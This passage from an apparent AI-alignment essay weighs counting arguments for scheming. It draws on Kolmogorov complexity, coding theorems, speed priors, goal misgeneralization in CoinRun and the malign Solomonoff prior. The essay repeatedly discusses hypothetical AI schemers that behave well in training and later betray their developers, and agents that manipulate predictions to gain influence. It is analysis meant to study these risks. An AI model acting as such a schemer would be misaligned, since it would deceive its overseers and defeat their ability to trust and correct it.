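The gap grows extremely slowly, though. Gács's original lower bound was a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length. The usual versions of that function stay below five for any practical length. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, replaced it with a function of order $\log\log n$ for strings of $n$ bits. For a million bits, $\log_2 \log_2 n$ is about 4.3, and for $2^{1000}$ bits, more than any computer could print, it is about 10. The exact bound also subtracts a term of order $\log\log\log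 n$ with an unspecified constant, so it may not guarantee any gap at realistic lengths.

Not every length has a string with a gap like this. Shen and colleagues ask readers to prove, as an exercise, that for infinitely many lengths $n$, no string of length $n$ has a gap above $\log\log\log n$.

### How much counting can add

A counting argument needs the upper bound more than the lower one, because it limits how far the number of programs can raise a probability above what the shortest program provides. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives it in the form

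$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; Km(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x) + 2\log_2 Km(x) + c.$$

The right-hand side has a short proof. Suppose $M(x)$ is more than $2^{-k}$.

1. Run all programs in parallel and collect every opening whose total has passed $2^{-k}$. These openings form a tree. It never has as many as $2^k$ branches, because the branches share a total probability of at most 1 and each has more than $2^{-k}$.
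2. Give each new branch a $k$-bit label. If a longer opening continues a branch from its tip, it keeps the label. If it forks off lower down, it gets a new one.
3. To print $x$, a program needs only the number $k$ and the label of a branch that contains $x$. It rebuilds the tree and prints the branch as it grows.

The program uses $k$ bits for the label and about $2\log_2 k$ more to state $k$. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a similar bound, where the extra term is the number of bits needed to describe the probability's size. In the finite theorem, codewords of every length fit on the same line, so a program doesn't have to state $k$ separately.

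A behaviour with a probability of $2^{-100}$ therefore has a program of at most about 113 bits, plus the constant. At $2^{-10{,}000}$, the gap between the shortest program's length and 10,000 bits is at most about 27 bits, again ignoring the constant. Counting can add no more than this gap, so a misaligned goal that is 10,000 bits simpler than the intended one keeps nearly all of its advantage. If it is only ten bits simpler, the gap could cancel the advantage or double it.

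The gap can only make a behaviour more probable than its shortest program suggests, so any effect it has favours counting over simplicity. But it doesn't favour misaligned goals. Gács and Day obtain their strings from a strategy in an adversarial game, and that strategy doesn't depend on what the strings mean. The intended behaviour could be the one whose programs are scattered across the line.

The class comparison also applies to unending outputs. For a finite list of openings, none of which is the beginning of another, *The EL Theorem* (2019) gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program whose output begins with one of them. The bound is $-\log_2$ of the list's total probability, plus the list's information about the halting sequence and some logarithmic terms. If a list of catastrophic openings has little information about the halting sequence and a total probability of $2^{-35{,}000}$,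 some program of roughly 35,000 bits produces one of them.

If an AI ever causes a catastrophe, a finite record of its actions up to that point is enough to show it, so we can build the class of catastrophic outputs from openings. But no finite record can rule out a later catastrophe. This difference makes the probability of good behaviour harder to approximate, but doesn't lower it.

### When the prior is computable

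The whole problem comes from requests that arrive without warning. If the building manager knew every team's final size in advance, it would be easy to allocate one piece of space to each division. In the same way, if an algorithm can compute the probabilities, it can divide the line in advance. Hutter cites the resulting theorem. For any computable probability distribution $\mu$ over unending outputs,

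$$Km(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + c,$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$.

A neural network with random starting values is a case of this kind, because it has finitely many possible settings and each gives an answer after a fixed amount of work. So a computer could in principle find the share of settings whose answers begin in a given way. Suppose it takes 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, to describe the network's structure and the rule for drawing its starting values. A behaviour that the network shows with probability $2^{-k}$ then has a program of at most about $k + 80{,}000$ bits. Building that description into the reference machine removes the 80,000 bits from this bound, which is one more reason to choose a machine that resembles the network.

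For behaviour before training, the practical uncertainty is therefore in the description of the network, not in the gap that Gács discovered. After training, the description of $\mu$ must also include the training data, unless the theorem is restated conditional on that data.

### A late change of behaviour

Two measures of a string's probability can be close while their predictions of the next bit are far apart. Hutter shows this with a specially built universal machine. One 64-bit program makes it print zeros forever. Each of $2^{64} - 2$ other 64-bit programs makes it print zeros up to a different step and then a 1. The remaining 64-bit string makes it run as an ordinary universal machine, so every ordinary program runs on the new machine with 64 extra bits.

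Let 0 stand for good behaviour and 1 for betrayal. For any given step, the shortest program that betrays at that step and the shortest program that never betrays are both 64 bits long. Someone who compares only the shortest programs would have no reason to favour either one at any step, and could make nearly $2^{64}$ wrong predictions while the AI always behaves well.

If we count the programs, the predictor's errors total about 44, not $2^{64}$. After $t - 1$ zeros, $2^{64} - t$ of the 64-bit programs are still possible, and only one of them betrays at step $t$. Adding up the chance of betrayal at every step gives the total.

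The count is less reassuring about the long run, because only one of the remaining programs never betrays. Halfway through the possible dates, $2^{63}$ programs are still left, so betrayal is almost certain eventually, even though it is very unlikely at the next step. This argument for schemers from number alone works only because the machine gives every date a code of the same length. On an ordinary machine, a program that betrays at step $t$ needs about $K(t)$ extra bits to specify the date, which multiplies its weight by about $2^{-K(t)}$. These factors add up to at most 1 over all dates, so however many dates there are, they can't raise the total weight above that of a single instruction to betray at some date. A schemer that waits for a good opportunity doesn't need a date, so its weight depends instead on the length of its check for opportunities.

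*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* concluded that, for typical data, the best-compressed continuation is in the long run also the most probable one. Hutter showed that this doesn't follow, because the earlier result fixed the probabilities only up to a constant factor, and such a factor can change which of two continuations is more probable.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives a guarantee for the predictor based on $M$. If a randomized program of $s$ bits generates the sequence, the predictor is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on most steps once the sequence is much longer than $s/\varepsilon^2$. With $s = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sequence must be much longer than ten million steps. The guarantee is weak for anyone worried about schemers, because it covers only most steps, and the one step on which an AI betrays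 its developers could be among the exceptions.

### Programs that list a set for ever

Suppose an AI's goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, and a program lists them one by one, forever if necessary. Two programs that list the same outcomes in different orders then specify the same goal. An outcome's absence from the list so far never shows that it is unacceptable, because it may still appear later.

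Let $R(S)$ be the chance that a random program lists exactly the set $S$, and $D(S)$ the length of the shortest program that does. Robert Solovay proved that $D(S)$ is at most about three times $-\log_2 R(S)$. Vereshchagin lowered the factor from three to two for finite sets in *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets*, and Shekhovtsov, Zakharov and Vereshchagin (2023) extended this to infinite sets in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*. Each bound also has an extra term that grows like the logarithm of $-\log_2 R(S)$.

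If random programs list a set with probability $2^{-100}$, Solovay's result guarantees that a program of about 300 bits lists it, and newer results reduce that to about 200 bits. The shortest such program can't be much below 100 bits, because it would by itself give the set a higher probability.

The factor of two comes from a game in which Alice moves cats and Bob moves ants between finite sets. The cats represent short programs, and the ants, which together weigh 1, represent random programs. Both can move only from a set to a larger one, just as a program's list can only grow. Alice must keep a cat on every set where the ants weigh at least $\varepsilon$. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ sets, Bob can put ants of weight $\varepsilon$ on that many at once, so Alice needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ cats. She sometimes needs more, since Bob can beat four cats when $\varepsilon$ is 1/4.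 Alice has a strategy that works with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cats. For $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$ this is $2^{200}$ cats, so naming one takes 200 bits.

Solovay's bound was higher because he reduced infinite sets to finite ones using a program that had to include a schedule of the times at which its running totals were reliable. The schedule added another $-\log_2 R(S)$ bits. The newer construction waits until enough probability has accumulated, so it doesn't need the schedule. Shekhovtsov and colleagues did not determine the best possible constant, which is at least 1 and at most 2.

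Ignoring constants and, for sets, the small extra term, these are the largest gaps that the two upper bounds allow:

| Probability of the object | Unending output | Set listed for ever |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-100}$ | 13 bits | 100 bits |
| $2^{-10{,}000}$ | 27 bits | 10,000 bits |
| $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | 40 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

Gaps as large as those for sets would make description length a poor guide to probability. Suppose the shortest program for an intended set of outcomes is 30,000 bits long and the shortest for a misaligned set is 20,000. If all we know is the factor of two, the intended set's probability could be anywhere from $2^{-30{,}000}$ to $2^{-15{,}000}$, and the misaligned set's anywhere from $2^{-20{,}000}$ to $2^{-10{,}000}$. The intended set could therefore be more probable even though its shortest program is 10,000 bits longer.

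So far, this is the only case in which the number of programs might matter as much as counting arguments need it to. But the table shows gaps that the proofs fail to rule out, and no one has found such gaps. Shekhovtsov and colleagues report only the trivial lower bound of 1 for the constant, and a constant of 1 would leave a logarithmic gap. A large gap could also raise the probability of either goal, since sets of acceptable outcomes and sets of catastrophic outcomes are both lists.

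We can usually avoid lists when the object is an AI's policy. If the AI eventually answers every input, a program can wait for its first answer, print it, and go on to the next input. The answers then form an unending output in a fixed order, so the smaller gap applies. A neural network meets this condition because it does a fixed amount of work for each word it produces. The larger gap matters only if we define the goal as a set of outcomes that nobody can put in order.

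### Many fast programs and one short slow one

The short programs that these theorems provide may have to run every other program on the machine, while a language model must produce its next word in a fraction of a second. So even if a goal has an enormous number of fast programs, the short program from the theorem could be too slow for a real AI to use.

Computer scientists have looked for coding theorems that hold under time limits, usually starting from a sampler, a fast program that turns random bits into a text. A program that draws a network's starting values is one example. Zhenjian Lu and Igor Oliveira proved in 2021 that a text a fast sampler produces with reasonable probability has a short description, even when running time counts. Their measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The program may use random bits as long as it prints the right text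 with probability at least 2/3.

With Marius Zimand, they improved the bound in 2022 to slightly more than twice $-\log_2$ of the probability, plus a term that grows like the logarithm of the text's length. A text with a probability of $2^{-100}$ then has a score of about 200, which could mean a 150-bit program that runs for $2^{50}$ steps, about a million billion. Each doubling of the running time adds only one to the score, so the program can be exponentially slow. This is a serious weakness if the question is about fast programs.

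*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) describes these results as falling short of the ideal and reviews what was known for programs that must finish within a polynomial number of steps. Earlier work had an optimal coding theorem for such programs only when the distribution's probabilities are quick to compute. The distribution over functions that random networks produce probably doesn't meet that condition. A computer can draw a random network quickly, but to find the share of all parameter settings that compute a particular function, it might have to check an astronomical number of them.

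The paper also distinguishes theorems that show a short description exists from theorems that provide a fast way to find it. A counting argument needs only an existence theorem, because a goal's probability doesn't depend on whether anyone can find its shortest program. Someone who wants to measure the description lengths of two goals needs a theorem that provides a fast way to find those descriptions.

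Counting could therefore have an advantage over simplicity when time is limited. A goal with many fast programs might have no fast program nearly as short as its probability suggests. For a goal with a probability of $2^{-100}$, the factor of two leaves room for a difference of about 100 bits. An argument for misalignment would need to show that misaligned goals have many fast programs but no short fast one, and that the intended goal doesn't fit this pattern. The usual examples of misaligned goals don't fit it either. "Gold coins, for ever", for instance, appears in the argument because it is short.

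Time limits may hurt some intended goals in a different way. "Whatever people would want after a thousand years of reflection" is a short description, but a program that computed it exactly would have to simulate the thousand years. A fast program would need an approximation, and a good approximation may take many more bits. Wanting gold coins requires no such calculation. But this is a disadvantage for one ambitious way of specifying human values. A developer who wants an AI to book flights correctly doesn't face it.

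### Does deception cost too much time?

Hubinger and Carlsmith both thought that a schemer's extra reasoning could count against it, and a speed prior gives this idea a formula. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind, and a simple version divides each program's weight by its running time $t$:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{2^{-\text{length}}}{t}.$$

A program that takes twice as long loses half its weight, the same as if it were one bit longer.

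This penalty is very small. If deception adds 10 percent to the running time, the penalty is $\log_2 1.1$, or about 0.14 bits. It would cancel even a ten-bit advantage in simplicity only if a schemer ran about a thousand times as long as an honest AI. To cancel 10,000 bits, the schemer would have to run $2^{10{,}000}$ times as long, which no physical system could do.

The result depends on how the prior penalizes running time. The formula uses the total running time, so the penalty for a 10 percent slowdown is about 0.14 bits after one answer and still 0.14 bits after a million. If the prior instead divided the weight by the running time of each answer in turn, the penalty would be 0.14 bits per answer, or about 137,500 bits after a million answers, which would outweigh all but the very largest simplicity advantages. Which version is closer to training is an empirical question.

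A schemer can also save time by using extra bits. It could decide once that it should behave well for now and store that conclusion, which would take almost no extra time. An AI that works out what its developers want before it acts, as Hubinger's Martin Luther does, also spends extra time. A preference for speed therefore favours an AI with the intended goal built in over both, so it could count against one of the safer kinds of AI as well as against schemers.

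Time doesn't limit neural networks in the way either prior assumes. A network performs the same number of steps for each word whether it uses them or not, so extra reasoning carries no penalty until the steps run out. If a task takes 80 percent of the available steps and deception adds a tenth to that, the schemer needs 88 percent, which fits. If the task takes 95 percent, the schemer needs 104.5 percent and has to do some part of the task worse. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can take more steps by writing more words, but developers can read those words, and a training method that rewards short answers would penalize them.

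## Account for what training data rules out

A prior gives each goal a probability before training, and the training data then change it. If a goal settles exactly what the AI does in training, it gives the data a probability of 1 when it fits them and 0 when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, training then works as a filter. Goals that don't fit drop out, and each goal $x$ that does fit ends up with

$$P(x \mid \text{data}) = \frac{m(x)}{\text{total } m \text{ of all goals that fit}}.$$

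The denominator is the same for every surviving goal, so the survivors keep their prior odds, as the green and grue hypotheses did. By Epstein and Levin's theorem, the denominator is usually close to the prior probability of the simplest goal that fits. A surviving goal 20 bits longer than the simplest one therefore has a probability of about one in a million after training, give or take the theorem's error terms.

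Training data do provide evidence against a schemer that imperfectly imitates an AI with the intended goal. Suppose that once in a million examples the schemer makes a mistake that the other AI wouldn't make. After ten million examples without such a mistake, the data favour the other AI by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 14 bits. After a billion, they favour it by about 1,443 bits. So the data fail to distinguish the two only if the schemer makes practically no mistakes, or if its mistakes are ones that any AI would make.

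### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a small case in which two goals fit the same data. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

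They also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels made the networks much better at pursuing it, and moving it in more levels helped further.

Later work repeated the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for a network to get them anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a network that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the network got it 59.13 percent of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time, because a player running right often touches the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was seeking the coin.

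One critic of counting arguments thinks the 2 percent result should surprise anyone who relies on them. A vast number of odd policies fit both the ordinary and the randomised levels, yet the network learned to go for the coin. A prior over programs would lead us to expect that, as a rough calculation shows. If 2,000 of 100,000 training levels have a misplaced coin, a policy that moves right except in a memorised list of levels needs about 14,000 bits just to specify the list, which a policy of going to the coin doesn't need.

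Training didn't always rule out goals that fitted the data imperfectly, though. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the network kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. "Go to the corner" no longer fitted the data exactly, but it still earned a good deal of reward.

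Even deciding which goal a network has learned takes a prior. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behaviour in the new levels: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of policies without goals. Both mixtures need prior weights. A goal has misgeneralised, on their definition, if the network earns little reward and its behaviour is more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of policies. Langosco and colleagues also admit that "go to the tall wall" would produce much the same behaviour in CoinRun as "go right", though their further tests favoured "go right".

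These networks couldn't have schemed, because they had no understanding that they were in training. A schemer would have picked up the coin wherever it was. Varied training data therefore rule out honest mistakes such as "go right" but not schemers, which can raise the schemers' share. To see the size of the effect in the invented example with three classes of goals, suppose new training data rule out short-term stand-ins for reward that hold fifteen sixteenths of that class's weight, and nothing else.

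| Class | Share before the new data | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the intended goal | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Short-term stand-ins for reward | 79.5% | 19.5% |
| Long-term goals that lead to deception | 19.9% | 78.0% |

The new data raise the probability of the intended goal by the same factor as that of the schemers, so they aren't harmful in themselves. But the odds between those two classes stay at 32 to 1, however many levels the developers add.

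### What it costs to behave well only in training

Those 32 to 1 odds assume that schemers have short descriptions. But adding a test for "in training" to a well-behaved program takes extra bits, which reduces its weight under the universal prior by the same factor as it reduced the count of one-megabyte files. If the test takes $t$ bits, all the programs that add it together have at most $2^{-t}$ times the weight of the program that always behaves well, however many betrayals are possible.

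One defender of counting arguments replied that a capable AI doesn't need a separate test or an added instruction to switch, because it can work out for itself when good behaviour stops being useful. If it understands its situation and wants almost anything in the long term, giving the right answers in training is the best way to get it. On this view, the schemer is a planner with a different goal, not a well-behaved program with something added, so the calculation above should compare the lengths of the two goals instead.

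The defender accepted that the ability to plan and deceive is unlikely under a simplicity prior, and that neither random networks nor GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had it. But the argument is about powerful AI, so it assumes that training has already produced that ability.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a planner that understands its situation takes 5,000 bits to describe, the intended goal adds 40 bits, and some long-term goal adds 35. Suppose also that a collection of habits, with no planner, could pass the same training.

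- If the habits take 4,000 bits, they beat the schemer by 1,035 bits, and scheming is out of the question.
- If the task is so varied that the habits take a million bits, the planners win. The schemer is then 5 bits ahead of the planner with the intended goal, which gives the odds of 32 to 1 again.

The argument therefore depends on the assumption that doing well in training already requires an AI that knows it is in training and plans for what comes afterwards. Either part of this assumption could be false on its own. For example, an AI might need to know a lot about its situation to answer questions about AI, yet have no goals beyond the current task. Long-term planning would then require extra bits, much as the test did. The defender agreed that if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom.

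### What good prediction guarantees

A learner that uses the universal prior makes very few mistakes, and one might hope that this alone would limit bad behaviour. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* writes out Ray Solomonoff's theorem on the subject. Suppose a source $\mu$ produces a sequence of bits, perhaps with some chance involved, and a program can compute its probabilities. Let $\mu(0 \mid x_{<t})$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is 0, given the bits before it, and $M(0 \mid x_{<t})$ the probability that the learner gives. Then

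$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu) + c,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences that the source might produce.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the learner's total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 347, plus the constant, even if it starts out knowing nothing about the source. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so, ignoring the constant, the learner can be that far off at no more than about 1,386 steps on average. Over a million steps of training, the mean squared error is at most about 0.00035.

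But a completely wrong prediction adds only 1. A learner that predicted perfectly for years and then gave one disastrous answer would use up 1 of its 347. The sum also doesn't limit when the errors come. Hutter (2007) writes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that after a fixed number of observations, such totals "give no guarantee on the next instance".

For a single step, Hutter could prove only a weak bound. After $n-1$ ones in a row, the learner gives a zero at step $n$ a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, so the probability again depends on how many bits it takes to specify the date. Suppose the number $2^{20}$ takes 10 bits to describe and a typical number of similar size takes 25. The learner then assigns a break in the pattern about 33,000 times as much probability at step $2^{20}$ as at an ordinary step nearby. Hutter doesn't find this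 completely absurd, since people did expect major software failures on 1 January 2000. None of this applies to a schemer that waits for an opportunity instead of a date.

Another of Hutter's bounds looks only at the errors still to come. After $n$ observations, their expected total is at most about

$$\big[K(\mu \mid \text{data}) + K(n)\big] \ln 2,$$

where $K(\mu \mid \text{data})$ is the source's description length once the machine has the data. His example is a camera that keeps sending the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on the total allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After the first picture, the bound on future errors allows only a handful, because the data now contain nearly everything there is to know about the source.

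For an AI, the first term measures how much of the intended behaviour the training data leave undetermined. If that is 50 bits and $K(n)$ is 25, the expected future error is at most about 52. Hutter's measure counts a completely wrong prediction as 2, so the bound allows about 26 of them, whereas a developer who fears a takeover wants to rule out even one.

### The coding theorem when the machine can read the data

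One would like to use the coding theorem after training too, with $K(x \mid y)$ in place of $K(x)$, where $y$ is the training data. Whether that works depends on how one defines the probability of $x$ given $y$. In ordinary probability theory, it is the probability of the pair divided by the total probability of $y$:

$$m(x \mid y) = \frac{m(x, y)}{\sum_z m(z, y)}.$$

*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) shows that no coding theorem holds for this ratio. By the ordinary theorem, the ratio's negative logarithm is $K(x, y) - K(y)$, up to a constant. By the rule for splitting a description, this equals, again up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for $x$ on a machine given both $y$ and the number $K(y)$. The machine can't work out $K(y)$ from $y$, because no algorithm computes $K$. For some data, being given $K(y)$ shortens the program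 by an amount that grows like the logarithm of the data's length, so no constant bounds the difference.

In practice the gap is small. For a trillion bits of training data, $K(y)$ takes about 40 bits to write down, so the extra number can shorten a goal's description by roughly 40 bits at most. This would help only goals whose description contains information about how far the training data can be compressed. It is hard to see why that would be true of misaligned goals more often than intended ones.

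The replacement leaves out the division. Put $y$ on a separate tape that the machine can read but not change, toss coins for the program as before, and let $m(x \mid y)$ be the chance that the output is $x$. Vitányi proves that

$$-\log_2 m(x \mid y) = K(x \mid y)$$

up to a constant that depends on neither $x$ nor $y$. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem in the same form. The proof gives each object a codeword to match its probability, as in the ordinary case, but with $y$ available throughout.

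The new theorem measures what is easy to produce from the data, which is different from the filter that Bayes' rule describes. With the data on the extra tape, "do the opposite of everything in the data" is a short program, although it fits none of the data. Anyone making a counting argument still has to check separately which easily produced results would pass training.

Where the theorem does help is with training as a whole. A training procedure takes in data and random numbers and puts out a network, so it defines a probability $P(x \mid y)$ for every possible result $x$. Vitányi shows that the universal version is never lower than this by more than a factor fixed by the procedure's own description. It follows that

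$$K(x \mid y) \le -\log_2 P(x \mid y) + K(P) + c.$$

If the training code takes 10 kilobytes, a network that it produces with probability $2^{-k}$ has a description of at most about $k + 80{,}000$ bits, given the data. So any network that training is likely to produce must be simple relative to the data, by this generous standard. But a short description doesn't make a network likely. Training might never produce a schemer that has one, and a counting argument works only if training is likely to produce a schemer.

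### Agents inside the best predictors

The programs that fit the data best may be nothing like a direct description of the source. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that, under the universal prior, many of them contain agents with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument in detail.

1. The prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can be very short. The post estimates that 16 bytes might be enough for the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, with a starting pattern and a rule for reading bits out of it. Its range for a universe with intelligent life is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
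2. Some of that life will have preferences and will come to understand the physics of its universe. It can then work out that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior, and that its own behaviour affects the predictions.
3. It can gain influence by making the bits that come out of its universe match what the other world's predictor observes. Once the predictor is used to it being right, it can bend a prediction that matters.

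These agents also have an advantage over a plain description of the observations because they can concentrate on worlds where someone is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours their universe. The post's guess is that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these give the agents an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, because a plain description needs that many bits to pick out the right place to look.

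A program that predicts well and then turns malign seems to need more bits than one that never turns. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers that the switch adds nothing to the program's length, because the agents chose that strategy and nobody wrote it into the program. The defender of counting arguments made the same argument about schemers.

A critic of Christiano objected that agents inside such a program cannot learn how it reads bits from their world. In the critic's example, a small machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, so the agents would have to guess among $3^{80}$ possibilities, a choice that takes 127 bits to specify. Christiano replied that the agents can control only a tiny fraction of the ways of reading out bits, but that the fraction that happens to match one particular camera on Earth is, in his view, much smaller. The dispute depends on which fraction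 is smaller, and neither side has measured them.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection, that the agents have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it, with less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply there is that such gaps are common, since methods of solving the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. For neural networks, this objection matters less than the fact that a network has a fixed number of steps for each word. It can't simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve, so Christiano's argument in its original form hardly applies.

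It therefore matters whether Hubinger's counting argument is the same as Christiano's. Someone who co-wrote the 2024 essay against counting arguments told Hubinger that his was just Christiano's repackaged. Hubinger answered that his criticism had nothing to do with that prior in particular, and stopped replying. He had said earlier that one should use whichever prior is closest to real networks and still simple enough to reason about, such as one that favours small circuits.

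The charge seems only partly right. Neither argument has to specify the switch separately, because both make good behaviour an agent's strategy. But Christiano's agents live in a simulated world and need a vast amount of computation, while in Hubinger's argument the AI itself is the agent and needs only enough computation to plan. Both arguments share the weakness of counting programs.

The essay's author suggested using the mathematical theory of very wide networks with random parameters instead. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. The author told him to go ahead and make that argument.

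## Check whether random networks favour simple functions as the universal prior does

A counting argument about random networks would at least start from a real procedure. A function's prior probability would be the chance that a network with random starting values computes it. But the coding theorem assumes a machine that can run every program, and a network can't do that because it has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of work.

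Half of the coding theorem holds for random networks. A function that they often compute must have a short description, apart from the bits needed to describe the network itself. The other half, that a function with a short description must be probable, can fail. A universal machine can run the short program if random coin flips produce it, but a network may have no way to run it. For example, a short program can compute any binary digit of π, but it takes longer to compute later ones. A network with a hundred layers would probably have to store the later digits, and very few settings of its parameters do that.

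### A bound that works in one direction

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) expresses the surviving half as a formula for any system $f$ that converts random inputs of size $n$ into outputs. For a network, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are whole functions.

1. Run $f$ on every possible input and list each output with its probability. A program needs only $f$ and $n$ to do this.
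2. Give each output $x$ a codeword of about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits.
3. The codeword describes $x$ to any machine that has $f$ and $n$, so $K(x \mid f, n) \le -\log_2 P(x) + c$.

If $f$ and $n$ take few bits to describe compared with $x$, we can leave them out. No algorithm computes $K$, so Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate $\tilde K$ from a compression method called Lempel–Ziv, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. That gives

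$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the system but not on $x$. To estimate $a$, they divide $\log_2$ of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of $\tilde K$. It was 0.32 for a model of how RNA molecules fold and 0.60 for a model of interest rates. They expect $b$ to be near zero by default.

Dingle and colleagues also require that the system be non-linear, have many outputs and far more inputs, and produce outputs that don't merely look random. The digits of π would break the last condition, because a compression method finds no pattern in them. The formula is an approximation they tested, not a theorem. A later paper, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, says it is still undetermined which systems show the effect.

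One system that is somewhat like a network doesn't favour simple outputs. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed table of random 1s and −1s and keeps only the signs of the results. Some outputs came up far more often than others, but they weren't the simple ones, because the table determined which outputs were common. When Dingle and colleagues instead built each table by shifting a single row, simple outputs were more common only if that row was simple.

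An untrained network should meet this condition, since a page of code can describe its structure and the rule for drawing its starting values. A trained language model doesn't, because the goals that came up most often when we changed it at random could depend on billions of learned parameters. The bound would then limit only $K(x \mid f)$, the description length for a machine that already has the model, much as Carlsmith takes the world model as given when he compares pointers.

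The bound is only an upper bound, so many outputs can lie far below it. In the RNA model, half of all inputs map to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so the total probability of these outputs is limited.

This is a difficulty for counting arguments. Suppose the bound gives the intended goal a probability of at most $2^{-40}$ and "gold coins, for ever" at most $2^{-30}$. The coin goal could still have a probability of $2^{-200}$ if the network has no convenient way to represent it. So a short description of a misaligned goal only puts an upper limit on its probability. It would tell us more to learn that the intended goal has no short description, since the bound would then make that goal improbable. But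 by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, that claim usually can't be proved and has to rest on judgement.

### Sampling small networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the idea to small networks. Each network took seven bits as input and gave one bit as output, with two layers of 40 units in between. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function came up.

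If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be about 1.5 in $10^{19}$. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Ranked by frequency, the function in place $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\, r}.$$

About 1 percent of random networks therefore compute the most common function. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the formula to all $2^{128}$ functions and estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion networks can directly cover only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolated. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

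The derivation can't explain results on such small functions. Any of them fits in a table of 128 bits, and describing the network probably takes more than that, so the unknown constant could outweigh everything else. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that their formula works well even outside the range where anyone can prove it, and these experiments support the conjecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues also studied how random four-layer networks sort 1,000 photographs into classes. The more probable ways of sorting them were again simpler, as measured by how many photographs lie close to a boundary between classes.

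Carlsmith had this kind of evidence in mind when he allowed for a bias towards simplicity before a model receives any reward, though he says he hasn't looked into it in depth.

### How strong the preference is

There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so most functions are complex. Whether a random network usually computes a simple one depends on the strength of the preference for simplicity, $r$, where each bit saved again multiplies the odds by $2^r$. All the functions of complexity $K$ together then have a probability proportional to

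$$2^K \times 2^{-rK} = 2^{(1-r)K}.$$

If $r$ is 1, as under the universal prior, every level of complexity is equally likely. If $r$ is 0.9, functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about 250 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary this strength. They used the same 128 inputs but ten layers of tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random starting weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs get unrelated answers. They drew 100 million settings of the weights for each of several spreads, from 1 to 8.

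With a spread of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as it would be if $r$ were 1. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a typical random network computed one of those. If we distribute the factor of $10^{25}$ evenly over 128 bits, $r$ is very roughly 0.65.

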